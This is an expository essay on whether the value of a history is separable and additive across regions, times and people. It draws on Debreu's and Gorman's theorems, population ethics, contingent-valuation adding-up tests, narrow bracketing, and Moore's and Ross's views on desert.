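# Are human values separable across space and time, and what follows for value fragility?

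## What does it mean for values to be separable across space and time?

In moral philosophy and economics, values are separable if a judge can rank the ways one part of the world might go without asking how the rest of it went. The strongest version treats total value as the sum of the values of what happens at each place and time. If value works this way, a terrible century on one planet reduces the total only by the value lost on that planet in that century. If value instead depends on how different places and times relate to one another, the same century can also lower the value of things in other places and times, even though nothing in them has changed. Separability therefore matters for value fragility, the thesis that a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values is worth little by the right ones.

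### Histories, regions and grain

A history is everything that happens in a world, at all places and times. To ask whether its value is the sum of the values of its parts, we have to divide it into regions, each a place over a period of time. The grain is the size of these regions, which can range from moments and lives to planets and galaxies.

A set of regions is separable if the ranking of what might happen there stays the same whatever happens elsewhere. The economist Ted Bergstrom states this condition for bundles of goods in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, and it applies directly to histories. Let (a, z) be a history with a in the chosen regions and z everywhere else. If (a, z) is at least as good as (b, z) for some z, then (a, z′) must be at least as good as (b, z′) for every other z′. However good or bad the rest of the world is, it doesn't affect the comparison as long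 as it is the same in both histories.

The grain, or size of the regions, matters because separability is easier to satisfy with larger regions. Suppose that early hardship makes a person's later success more valuable. Separability then fails if the regions are years, but it may hold if they are whole lives, because the interaction falls within one region. If the whole history is a single region, the claim is empty, because the total value is a sum of one term. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, accordingly ascribes separability to the views it discusses only at some grain. It leaves open whether the natural unit is a planet lasting an epoch or a brief experience running on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

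Separability is a claim about final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, and not about instrumental value, which a thing has for what it brings about. It is therefore compatible with causal effects between regions, such as a good harvest in one decade affecting the next. Someone who rejects separability believes in holistic value, which depends on relations between regions and can't be found by judging each region alone. One kind of holistic value is history-dependent, meaning that the worth of what happens now depends on what happened before, beyond any causal effects. Other kinds don't depend on the past. In a ranking that isn't a sum of regional values, the worth of today can depend only on how it fits with what comes later.

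### From separable to additive

Value is additive if some function of this form ranks histories correctly:

V(h) = Σ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is what happens in region i of history h, and vᵢ is a rule that turns the contents of that region into a number. Any ranking given by such a sum is separable, because when two histories match in a region, the terms for that region cancel in the comparison. Conversely, if a ranking is complete and continuous, at least three regions matter to it, and every set of regions is separable, then a sum of this form represents it. According to Bergstrom, the economist Gérard Debreu gave the first satisfactorily general proof of this in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959, published in print in 1960).

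Continuity means, roughly, that small changes in a region never cause jumps in the ranking. This excludes some views that people hold. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, study populations instead of regions and note that a separable ranking may fail to be additive because it leaves some pairs unranked or because it violates the Archimedean condition, which requires that enough small improvements outweigh a large one. For example, someone who thinks that no number of mild pleasures could make up for one great work of art may accept separability but deny that total value is a sum of ordinary numbers.

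Three regions are required because the separability condition is too easy to satisfy with two. Bergstrom gives the score x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂², which always rises when either region improves, so each region is separable on its own. But adding a separate score for each region can't reproduce the ranking this gives. The histories (1, 1) and (3, 0) both score 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both score 17. If a sum did reproduce the ranking, we could write these two ties as equations, add them and cancel the common terms to show that (1, 2) ties with (8, 0), but those histories score 7 and 8. For two regions Debreu therefore needed a stronger condition, called double cancellation, which says that this kind of cancelling never leads to a contradiction.

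When a sum exists, it is unique except that we can multiply all the vᵢ by the same positive factor and add a constant to each. The zero point of a region's worth is therefore a convention, but we can still compare how much difference a change makes in one region with how much a change makes in another.

Checking every set of regions would be impractical, since ten regions already have 1,022 sets that are neither empty nor the whole. W. M. Gorman's paper *The Structure of Utility Functions* (1968) makes most of these checks unnecessary, and a later paper, *On separability*, proves an analogue of Gorman's theorem. If two separable sets overlap without either containing the other, and the shared part and both leftover parts matter whatever the rest of the world is like, then their union, overlap and differences are also separable. For ten consecutive centuries, applying this result repeatedly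 reduces the number of checks to nine, one for each pair of neighbouring centuries.

Given Debreu's other conditions, anyone who accepts even the local claim that each pair of neighbouring centuries can be evaluated on its own must accept the whole sum. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, reach a similar result for tables of numbers. Suppose the rows are planets, the columns are centuries, and each entry measures how well that planet does in that century. Suppose also that one can rank each planet's timeline without looking at other planets, and each century without looking at other centuries. Given continuity and some conditions on which tables are possible, value is then a sum over single entries. The theorem therefore rules out judging each planet's timeline as a whole, including its shape and order of events, while also judging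 each century by itself. Mongin and Pivato remark that such a result is either a characterisation or an impossibility theorem, depending on what one thinks of the sum.

### Three regions, with numbers

Suppose there are three regions, each with a score for how well things go there, and two ways to value the whole. The first multiplies the scores. The second adds them and then subtracts half the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which might appeal to someone who dislikes inequality between regions.

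| History (regions 1, 2, 3) | Product | Sum minus half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5) | 125 | 15 |
| (4, 7, 5) | 140 | 14.5 |
| (5, 5, 10) | 250 | 17.5 |
| (4, 7, 10) | 280 | 18 |

The product looks thoroughly holistic, but its ranking fits a sum. Take logarithms, and multiplying the scores becomes adding them, with the order of histories unchanged. The pair (4, 7) beats (5, 5) whatever the third region is like, provided its score stays above zero. (If a region can score exactly zero, the whole product is zero and the other regions stop mattering, so separability fails there.)

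No sum can fit the last column. When the third region is at 5, (5, 5) is better than (4, 7), but when the third region is at 10, (4, 7) is better. A sum would need v₁(5) + v₂(5) to be both greater and smaller than v₁(4) + v₂(7), which is impossible for any choice of v₁, v₂ and v₃. Checking one region at a time would have missed the problem, because on this view raising a single region's score is always an improvement, other things equal. The problem appears only when we compare the same trade between two regions at different scores for the third.

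### Separable across what?

Histories can be divided in ways other than by place and period, and value may add up across one division but not another. The philosopher John Broome, in *Population, separability, and discounting*, shows this for times and persons. In one world people live for two years each, in another for four, and at every moment in both worlds exactly two people are alive and equally well off. Anyone who values the worlds moment by moment has to call them equally good, but most people think the world with longer lives is better. Broome makes the same point about equality. If the old are always better off than the young, but everyone takes a turn at both, each moment may look just like a moment in a world where some people are badly off for life, and the difference shows only when one follows each person over time.

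A ranking of uncertain prospects can also be separable across chance outcomes, meaning that how much each possible outcome counts doesn't depend on what else might have happened. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) treats additivity over risk and additivity over individuals as distinct dimensions, and derives both from weak dominance conditions along with other axioms.

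Calling value "additive" can mean that a sum correctly ranks histories that are certain to happen or, more strongly, that the sum is also the scale for weighing gambles. Suppose two regions can each score 4 (good) or 1 (poor). Multiplying the scores and adding their logarithms give the same ranking of histories that are certain to happen. But compare a coin toss that makes both regions good or both poor with a guarantee of one good and one poor. The two are equally good on the logarithmic scale, while on the product scale the toss averages 8.5 and the guarantee is worth 4. When one region slips from 4 to 1, the product falls by 12 if the other region scores 4 but by only 3 if it scores 1. So the idea that a mistake affects only its own region's value needs the stronger meaning. Forethought defines quantities of value by gambles, so on its definition a ranking that merely fits a sum is not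 enough.

People easily confuse regions with attributes, such as happiness or freedom. Forethought considers a model in which the value of the future is the product of factors like happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a bad score on one factor ruins the total. Multiplying attributes doesn't by itself rule out separability across regions. Suppose each region's value is its happiness multiplied by its freedom, and the value of the history is the sum over regions. A planet of contented slaves is then worth nothing, but it doesn't reduce the value of the planet next door. Value can also be separable across attributes but not across regions. If someone adds total happiness to the variety found across all planets, the value of one planet's culture depends on what the others are like. Diversity within a single planet would not create this dependence.

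### What additivity leaves open

An additive view can have diminishing returns. Prioritarianism, for example, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It puts each person's welfare through a function that flattens as welfare rises and then adds the results, so Tarsney and Thomas count it as additive. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their mean welfare, is not additive, because what a new person contributes depends on how well off everyone else is. Each rule vᵢ can curve as much as one likes, but it can depend only on what happens in its own region.

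The rules may also differ from region to region. A view that counts events on Earth ten times as heavily as the same events elsewhere is parochial but still additive. Time discounting, which gives later goods less weight, is also additive in its standard form. Broome points out that it presupposes separability, because each time must have its own value before that value can be discounted. If each year counts 2 per cent less than the one before, an endless run of equally good years is worth only fifty times as much as the first year.

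A view is linear in resources if twice the resources, used equally well, yield twice the value. The discounting view is additive but not linear, because it sums value across years but gives almost no weight to doubling an already very long future. Forethought writes that, at large enough scales, a view is separable in resources if and only if it is linear. This is right for views that give the same contents the same value wherever and whenever they occur, but the discounting view gives them less value the later they occur.

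### The redescription problem

With enough effort, one can make nearly any ranking additive. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Is value additive?* considers the view, often attributed to Kant, that happiness is good in the virtuous and bad in the vicious. On this view, the values of happiness and virtue do not simply add. Schwarz replies that there is a further value, something like getting what one deserves, and that the sum comes out right once it is included. He treats additivity as a rule for organising one's thinking, and grants that it is compatible with any assignment of value. As a last resort, one can assign value only to complete descriptions of everything that matters.

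For regions, a defender of separability can include the past in the description of the present. Suppose a celebration is worth less if it follows a broken promise. The defender can add "follows a broken promise" to the description of the region where the celebration takes place and give that description a lower value, so that the total is again the sum of the regions' values. But this removes every possible test of separability. A test has to change the first region while holding the second fixed, and now the second region's description changes whenever the promise in the first does. There is no history in which people keep the promise and the celebration follows a broken one. Mongin and Pivato note that Debreu and Gorman both assumed that every combination of contents is possible. Mongin and Pivato need a weaker assumption, but no theorem can use comparisons between histories that do not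 exist.

The claim therefore has content only if each region's description is limited to what is inside that region. A duplicate test makes this limit fairly precise. If two regions are alike in everything that goes on inside them, they get the same description and the same number. The later region's description can include grief over the broken promise and a letter recording it, but not whether the letter is true.

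Some ways of assigning value to times pass this test, and others look doubtful. To include the value of longevity in a moment-by-moment sum, Broome proposes subtracting a fixed amount for each new person at the time that person comes into existence. Longer lives then mean fewer subtractions. This repair seems fair because a birth has a date, but it relies on a contested view in population ethics. Broome rejects Iwao Hirose's repair, which subtracts, at the time of death, the years of life the person lost. Those years already count as a gain in the world where the person goes on living, so the subtraction counts them twice.

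One can deny separability by rejecting either of two principles that Campbell Brown distinguishes in *Two kinds of holism about values*. These are additivism, on which the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and invariabilism, on which a part keeps the same value in every whole. G. E. Moore rejected the first and Jonathan Dancy the second. Fletcher, in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, disputes Brown's preference for Moore, but this dispute hardly matters for separability, since an additive view of regions needs both principles. Brown calls their conjunction atomism and considers it absurd. That is easy to believe of a single chord in a symphony, but less obvious for regions the size of a planet or a galaxy, where most of the relations that people care about fall inside one region.

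### What would count as evidence

Testing separability means looking for reversals. A reversal is a pair of possible outcomes for a set of regions, each described only by what happens in those regions, where one outcome is better against one background and the other is better against a different background. A single convincing reversal refutes separability at that grain, as the inequality example did above. Failing to find one is weaker evidence for separability, because some backgrounds always remain untested. Philosophers look for reversals by considering cases, and experimenters by asking people to choose. The experiments provide direct evidence only about what people value, so connecting their results to what is valuable takes a further argument.

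Causal effects between regions can make a preference about one region reverse when another region changes, even if no such reversal exists in final value. Bergstrom illustrates a failure of separability with a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle when there is petrol and the bicycle when there is none. This doesn't show that the commuter's final values are holistic, since the commuter may just care about getting to work in comfort. Similarly, a town's second hospital may seem less valuable than its first only because fewer patients need it. We can test whether final values are separable by spelling out all the effects, assigning each to the region where it occurs, and then comparing the options again.

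People also make mistakes. Forethought cites evidence that the amount people will pay for charitable work often depends little on its scale. Someone who offers nearly the same amount to rescue two regions as to rescue one may place little value on rescuing the second once the first is safe, or they may not have taken in the number. One way to check is to show them the two offers side by side and ask whether they stand by their answer.

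Judging choices one at a time distorts the evidence in the other direction, making values look more separable than they are. The economics paper *Myopic Separability* cites behavioural evidence that people frequently "narrow bracket" choices over time, making each decision without working through how it connects to the others. Someone who considers this year's spending and next year's separately will give answers that look separable, even if they would care about the overall pattern when shown it. Surveys that ask about one region at a time have the same flaw. The widespread use of additive models in economics is also weak evidence of separability, because economists often adopt them for convenience. *Myopic Separability* lists Irving Fisher, John Hicks and Robert Lucas among those averse to requiring that preferences take this form. A fair test has to let people compare whole histories.

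## Should value add up across places and people, and do people's valuations add up?

The strongest argument for separability starts from a problem with average utilitarianism, which makes the value of a new life depend on people we cannot affect.

### Ancient Egyptians and the decision to have a child

Suppose ten people live on an island, each with a welfare of 60, and two of them are deciding whether to have a child whose welfare would be 50, which is a good life. Ninety other people lived on the far side of the world, but they died out centuries ago and left no trace on the island. The table gives the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, under two assumptions about the ninety people's welfare.

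| Welfare of each of the ninety | Average without the child | Average with the child |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33.00 | 33.17 |
| 80 | 78.00 | 77.72 |

Under average utilitarianism, the child makes the world better if the ninety had hard lives and worse if they had splendid ones, even though the child lives the same life among the same people in both cases. Adding one person at welfare w to n people with mean welfare m changes the mean by (w − m)/(n + 1), so the newcomer raises the mean only if w is greater than m. Under total utilitarianism, the child adds 50 in both rows.

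The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected to the average view in his 1981 review essay *Problems of Population Theory*. He wrote that it is hard to see why the number and welfare of people in the Stone Age should bear on whether someone has a child now. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) used ancient Egyptians instead, and philosophers now call this the Egyptology objection. On the average view, a couple who knew everything about their child's life and its effects on everybody it would ever meet would still need to know how many people lived in the past and how well their lives went.

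An averager could leave the dead out, since nobody can affect them, but which of two options gives the higher average can depend on whether the dead are counted. In an example of McMahan's, we can add either 100,000 people at welfare 5 or 1,000 people at welfare 50. Ten thousand people are alive, all at welfare 1, and a million people who lived in the recent past were also at 1. If the average covers the living and the dead, the larger group brings it to 1.36 and the smaller group to 1.05. If it covers only the living, the larger group brings it to 4.64 and the smaller to 5.45. McMahan objects that the choice of whom to include in the average is arbitrary.

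McMahan allows that comparing a child with its contemporaries might matter for equality. The philosopher Kalle Grill has since proposed a view that separates contemporaries from other people in roughly this way. It averages the lifetime welfare of the people born in each period and then adds up the averages, so it is additive across birth cohorts but not within them. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that being born at the same time is no better a reason for one life to bear on another. On Grill's view, an ancient Mesoamerican's reasons for having a child would depend on how the Egyptians were doing across an ocean nobody could cross. If animals count, a couple might have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when cicadas hatch. If distant aliens count, special relativity adds a further problem. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which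 faraway births fall in the same year, so the ranking of histories would depend on how fast the person ranking them is travelling. Views that give later goods less weight face a version of the same problem.

There is also a flaw that the average and total views don't share. In the table below, the same three people exist in both outcomes, but one of them is born in the first period in one outcome and in the second period in the other.

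| | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 21 and 31 (average 26) | 11 (average 11) | 37 |
| Second outcome | 30 (average 30) | 10 and 20 (average 15) | 45 |

Everyone is one point worse off in the second outcome, yet the total of the cohort averages is eight points higher. The person who moves was below average in the first cohort and is above average in the second, so the move raises both averages. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that value resides in people, not in birth cohorts. Similarly, adding something up across regions of a history, such as centuries or planets, doesn't count in a view's favor if the thing it adds up isn't what matters.

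### What full separability commits one to

Suppose we generalise from the Egyptians and say that unaffected people never make a difference to which of two outcomes is better. Tarsney and colleagues call this full separability, and it leads to a sum if we grant four more assumptions. It must not matter which person has which life. Any two populations must be comparable. An outcome that is better for some people and worse for none must be better. And the ranking must be continuous. The value of a population is then

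V = Σ [g(w) − g(c)]

where w is a person's lifetime welfare, g is a function that rises with welfare, and c is a threshold that a life has to pass to improve the world. Total utilitarianism sets c at zero and uses welfare as it stands. Prioritarianism lets g flatten out.

Teruji Thomas sets out this route in the chapter *Separability and Population Ethics* (2022), which presents separability as plausible at least as a principle of beneficence, the part of ethics that concerns doing people good. Someone may accept the principle for people's welfare and still think that other things contribute to the value of a history.

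Even within beneficence, adding up welfare leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. With the threshold at zero, ten billion people at welfare 100 come out worse than two trillion people at welfare 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Raising the threshold to 5 avoids it, since each of the two trillion now counts as −4. But then adding ten thousand people at welfare 1 lowers the world's value more (by 40,000) than adding a hundred people in agony at −300 does (by 30,500), which looks at least as bad as the Repugnant Conclusion.

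Giving up separability in favour of averages doesn't remove this second kind of trouble. Tarsney and colleagues start with ten people at welfare 10 and compare two additions. Adding one person whose life is bad, at −1, lowers the average to 9. Adding two people whose lives are mildly good, at 1 each, lowers it to 8.5. So on the average view, it is better to add the person whose life is bad. These puzzles count against particular sums, but they give little reason to drop summing altogether.

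John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) has a different argument for separability between people, which doesn't rely on anyone's reaction to remote strangers. It starts from risk, and builds on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose Ann and Bob can each end up with 1 or 0, and we can toss a coin in one of two ways. In the first toss, heads gives 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, and tails does the reverse. In the second, heads gives 1 to both and tails gives 0 to both. Either way, each of them faces an even chance of 1. If a gamble's overall value depends only on how good it is for each person, the two tosses are equally good. Write V(a, b) for the value of an outcome in which Ann gets a and Bob gets b, and suppose we value gambles by their average. Then

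V(1, 0) + V(0, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(0, 0)

and moving two terms across gives

V(1, 1) − V(0, 1) = V(1, 0) − V(0, 0)

The left side is the value of raising Ann from 0 to 1 when Bob has 1, and the right side is the value of the same change when Bob has 0. They are equal, so Ann's gain has the same value whatever happens to Bob. This is additivity in the stronger sense, where the sum is also the scale for weighing gambles.

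Someone who thinks inequality makes the world worse will reject the first step. They'll prefer the second toss, because it never leaves one person ahead of the other. Broome answers that unfairness harms the person who gets less, so it counts as part of that person's own good. The first toss is then worse for each of Ann and Bob, and we can still add up what is good for each.

This works for people but is awkward for places. Whether Ann suffers an unfairness depends on what Bob has. If Bob lives on another planet, an exact duplicate of Ann's planet could be better than the original because it had no richer neighbour, and the duplicate test doesn't allow that. So anyone who finds inequality between planets unfair can follow Broome and add up value across people, but can't add it up across planets.

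The argument also doesn't apply to moments within a life, where Broome's own point about longer lives counts against adding up value. His *Weighing Lives* (2004) adds value across lives but not across times.

### Promises made to the dead

The Egyptology objection concerns how well strangers lived, and it's less clear that it applies to people who have some connection to us. Tarsney and colleagues, who press the objection hard against averages, say that it doesn't force anyone to accept full separability. Their example is an egalitarian who minds inequality only between people who share a political community or trade with one another. This person might think it bad to create someone whose life would be slightly good but much worse than the lives of everyone around them. That judgment is disputable, but it isn't absurd in the way that consulting an archaeologist about the decision would be.

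Suppose an old man with no family asks his neighbours to keep up his orchard after he dies, and they promise to do so. The land would be slightly more useful as a vegetable field. If he had asked for nothing, the field would be the better use. Because they promised, many people will think it better to keep the orchard. The two options for the land are the same with or without the promise, so if these judgments are about final value, the past promise reverses the ranking of the options.

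The holist can add that this case is no more absurd when set in Egypt. Imagine custodians who have passed down the duty of looking after a sealed tomb for three thousand years. Someone finds a papyrus showing that the founders promised never to open it. The papyrus would be highly relevant to whether the custodians should open the tomb now. So research in Egyptology can bear on some decisions. The original case seemed absurd because the Egyptians' *welfare* was supposed to bear on a decision that had nothing to do with them.

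A separabilist has two good answers. One is that a promise changes what people ought to do but not the value of the outcome. To test this, suppose the neighbours who made the promise move abroad, and a flood determines whether the land ends up as orchard or field. Some people will say that the promise still makes it better if the flood spares the orchard. But anyone who thinks the promise matters only while the neighbours are choosing is making a judgment about duty, which is compatible with separability as a claim about value.

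The other answer is to use larger regions, so that the promise and its keeping fall inside the same one. This gives up separability across centuries to keep it across, say, planets that never interact. But it's not obvious how large the regions should be. Tarsney and colleagues observe that morally significant relations aren't transitive. A chain of such relations may connect you to an ancient Egyptian with whom you have no such relation yourself. They use this to argue against summing over subgroups of a population, since the relations don't sort people into neat groups. The same argument applies to periods of history, because some promise, debt or friendship will cross any boundary we draw between one century and the next.

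So a region may have to contain an entire civilisation from beginning to end. Value could still be separable between civilisations that never have contact. The original objection is most persuasive here, because the welfare of unreachable aliens seems to have no bearing on what we should do. But this limited separability is less satisfying if one civilisation spreads from a single planet across many galaxies. Those galaxies may all belong to one region, because they would share a past and the settlers would take their obligations with them.

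### Asking people what the parts and the whole are worth

All this relies on judgments about cases, many made by professional philosophers. Economists have asked many more people a related question. In contingent valuation, a survey asks people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as protection for a wilderness. An adding-up test compares what they would pay for a bundle with the sum of what they would pay for its parts.

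In 1992 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch published a telephone survey of the Vancouver region that started a long quarrel. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, summarises it. One group put a value on a long list of environmental services: wilderness, wildlife, parks, disaster preparedness, clean air, clean water and waste treatment. They then said how much of that amount was for disaster preparedness, and how much of that was for rescue equipment and personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness. A third group heard only about rescue. These were the mean answers:

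| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

The groups' first numbers were about the same, although the third group was buying a small fraction of what the first was. The medians didn't differ significantly either. If we take the $123 at face value and suppose that values add up, everything else on the list, from clean air to wildlife, is worth $13. People asked only about rescue crews valued them nearly nine times as highly as people who reached them at the end of a list.

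Standard economic theory allows for some of this. Paying for one thing leaves less money for the next (an income effect), and protecting one lake may make a second less important to someone who only wants a place to swim (a substitution effect). The amounts people offer for each part alone can therefore add up to more than they'd offer for the whole, without any inconsistency. But these effects are unlikely to explain the Vancouver result, because clean water is a poor substitute for an ambulance and pledging $136 doesn't make a household noticeably poorer.

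A better test allows for these effects by valuing the parts in order:

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, once A is in place and paid for)

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most that someone would give up for something. Suppose a person would pay $60 for either of two lakes alone and $90 for both. The simple comparison adds the two separate amounts to get $120, which is more than the $90 for both. The ordered test values the second lake after the person has the first and has paid $60 for it. The second lake is then worth $30, and 60 + 30 = 90. The amounts in the ordered test add up for any consistent set of preferences, because each payment returns the person to their original level of satisfaction.

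The person in the example values the second lake less than the first, so their values aren't additive, yet they pass the ordered test. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether someone's values are separable. Failing it shows either that the answers don't express consistent preferences of any kind, separable or holistic, or that something went wrong with the survey. The simple comparison could in principle reveal a failure of additivity, but only if we could first remove the effects of income, causal substitution between the goods, and confusion.

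Most of the dispute has been over whether surveys pass adding-up tests at all. Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Mike Denning (1993) asked people what they would pay to protect wilderness areas in the western United States, one at a time and in combination, and found that the separate amounts added up to more than the amount for the combination. Diamond and Hausman (1994) wrote in *Contingent Valuation* that they knew of no survey that had passed an adding-up test. In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) valued a package of water improvements part by part, in order, using a procedure meant to induce truthful answers, and the sum of the parts again failed to match the whole.

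The economist John Whitehead thinks this last failure is an artefact. In *A Comment on “An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations”*, he argues that the team didn't follow the theory that the test requires. Whitehead, who had admitted a mistake in an earlier critique, rechecks the statistics in *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024). In one reanalysis, the four parts add up to $1,114, which is within the 95 per cent interval for the whole package ($234 to $2,062), so the data don't reject adding up.

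But an interval that wide would also contain a sum of $300 or $2,000, so it's hardly evidence that people's valuations add up. With medians the gap is even larger, at $201 for the whole against $4,904 for the sum of the parts, and the interval again contains both. Whitehead's more damaging finding is that, after weighting, the share of people willing to pay for the whole package did not reliably fall as the price rose. If respondents are nearly as willing to pay a high price as a low one, we can't learn much about their values from the price they accept.

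Much of this literature has financial ties to oil spills. Exxon paid for the volume containing the wilderness study. Whitehead, who consulted for the State of Florida on damages from the Deepwater Horizon spill, reports that BP funded the 2015 test after that spill. Each side's conclusion suits its client, but the Vancouver survey, on which much of the case rests, predates the BP dispute and is easy to follow without statistics.

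Researchers have offered several explanations for why people answer this way. Kahneman and Knetsch thought that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, the "warm glow" of giving, which a small good cause can supply about as well as a large one. Bishop doubts this because the same effects occur with ordinary private goods and in experiments with real transactions, where nobody is earning credit for helping the environment. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran eleven experiments. The results were generally inconsistent with warm glow, with people treating the question as a request for a contribution, and with people having fixed budgets for certain kinds of goods. They favour prominence as the explanation, meaning that some features of a good stand out and people give too little weight to its quantity. Defenders of the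 surveys blame the questionnaires. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* cites Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson's 1989 warning that respondents may confuse the good in question with a larger or smaller one.

None of these explanations requires value to be holistic. Someone in the third Vancouver group who offers $123 for rescue crews probably doesn't believe that clean air makes rescue crews less worth having. The results support neither holism nor separability.

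### Choosing one thing at a time

The classic demonstration of narrow bracketing, the habit that can make holistic values look separable, comes from Amos Tversky and Kahneman in 1981. They asked people to make two choices, and told them to consider the pair before deciding:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

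Most people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Almost nobody chose it. People had to add the two choices together to see that it was better, and most didn't, even though the instructions told them to look at both.

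Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment for real money in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), and 28 per cent of participants still picked the combination that was certain to be worse. That figure understates how common narrow bracketing is, because someone who considers each choice separately can still avoid the worse combination if their tastes happen to favour the right options. Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a model to all the choices, including those in a large survey, and estimated that 89 per cent of people bracket narrowly.

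Andrew Ellis and David Freeman looked for the habit more directly in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2024), with experiments on investing, shopping and dividing money between people. Between 40 and 43 per cent of subjects behaved exactly as if they took each decision alone, and at most 15 per cent exactly as if they considered the decisions together. After an adjustment for how wide a range of behaviour each model allows, narrow bracketing best described 74 per cent of subjects.

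Narrow bracketing would also help explain the adding-up failures. If each group of respondents sees one good cause and offers the amount they usually give to one, four groups that each value one part will together offer about four times as much as one group valuing the whole. This fits the Vancouver numbers well, though neither bracketing study tested it.

People who make decisions one at a time can appear to have separable values when they don't, as an example about sharing money shows. Suppose you want two strangers, Ann and Bob, to end up with equal amounts. You face two decisions. In the first, you can give them $5 each or give $14 to Ann alone. In the second, the choice is between $5 each and $14 to Bob alone. If you take the decisions separately, you'll choose $5 each both times, and they'll finish with $10 apiece. If you take them together, you'll choose the $14 both times, and Ann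 and Bob will still be equal but each be $4 better off. An experimenter who saw only the separate choices would find that your answer to one never depended on the other, and might well conclude that your values are separable. But you care about equality, so how much you value giving money to Ann depends on how much Bob gets.

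## Do desert and promises make the value of an event depend on its past?

Many people think it is worse when a kind person suffers than when a cruel one does. If they're right and what people deserve depends on what they did long ago, we can't tell how bad today's suffering is by looking only at today. Most of the philosophy on this question goes back to G. E. Moore.

### Organic unities

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole whose value differs from that sum an organic unity. One example is being conscious of a beautiful object, which Moore thought was very valuable. The object has little or no value if nobody sees it, and consciousness alone doesn't seem to add much, since we are also conscious when we stare at a blank wall.

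Moore held that the parts keep the value they had on their own and that the extra value belongs to the whole. A whole can be valuable without each part being valuable, just as two stones are two without each stone being two.

Punishment is a more important example for separability, because its parts happen at different times. In a later chapter, *The Ideal*, Moore considers a whole composed of two evils, wickedness and pain. Moore doubts that this whole is ever good, but thinks it can be less bad than either part alone. Suppose the wickedness is worth −10, the pain is worth −5, and their combination adds 11, for a total of −4. If the wicked deed has already happened, the pain raises the total from −10 to −4, even though the pain is itself bad and has no good effects. *Retribution and organic unities* (2006) points out that Moore's view rules out any retributivism on which punishing the guilty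 is good in itself, since the pain is still worth −5.

Most of the other standard examples are compatible with adding up value across places and times. In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) discusses malicious pleasure. Pleasure is good and suffering is bad, but someone's being pleased at another person's suffering seems at least as bad as the suffering alone. In *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, Zimmerman (2015) notes that the other person may not actually be suffering, because malicious people only need to believe that their victims are. So this evil can exist in one mind at one moment, and a sum over regions can count it there. In punishment, by contrast, decades may separate the deed from the pain.

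### Two worlds with the same virtue and the same happiness

W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) compares two worlds that contain the same total amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, while in the other it's the reverse. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first world much better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross counted four things as good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and justice, by which he meant happiness in proportion to virtue. The first three are states of mind, and justice is a relation between states of mind.

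This comparison doesn't yet show that the past matters. Virtue and vice are dispositions, so a person can be cruel and happy at the same time, and we can count the mismatch at that moment. To test whether the past matters, we need a case where the vice is gone by the time the happiness arrives. Suppose someone betrayed a friend to the secret police at 25, and at 80 is gentle and doesn't remember it. Does the betrayal affect how good it would be if they spent their last years in comfort? It does if people deserve things for what they have done, but not if they deserve things only for what they are now, in which case desert is compatible with separability across times.

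Many people who choose the second answer would rank the possibilities like this:

| | Flourishes later | Suffers later |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent earlier | Best | Worst |
| Wrongdoer earlier | Third | Second |

Adding separate scores for the earlier and later periods cannot reproduce this ranking. Suppose an innocent past scores i, a guilty past scores w, later flourishing scores f, and later suffering scores s. The first row requires i + f > i + s, so f > s. The second row requires w + s > w + f, so s > f.

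Many people reject the second row. They think that suffering is always bad, but less bad when the sufferer is guilty. Ross's comparison leads to a reversal on their view too. Suppose that either Ann or Bill did something terrible long ago, that the other is innocent, and that nothing about them today shows who is guilty. One of them will now flourish and the other will suffer. It is better that Ann flourishes if Bill is guilty, and better that Bill flourishes if Ann is. So how we rank the two possible presents depends on the past. This reversal only requires thinking that if one of the two must suffer, it should be the guilty one, not that suffering ever improves anything.

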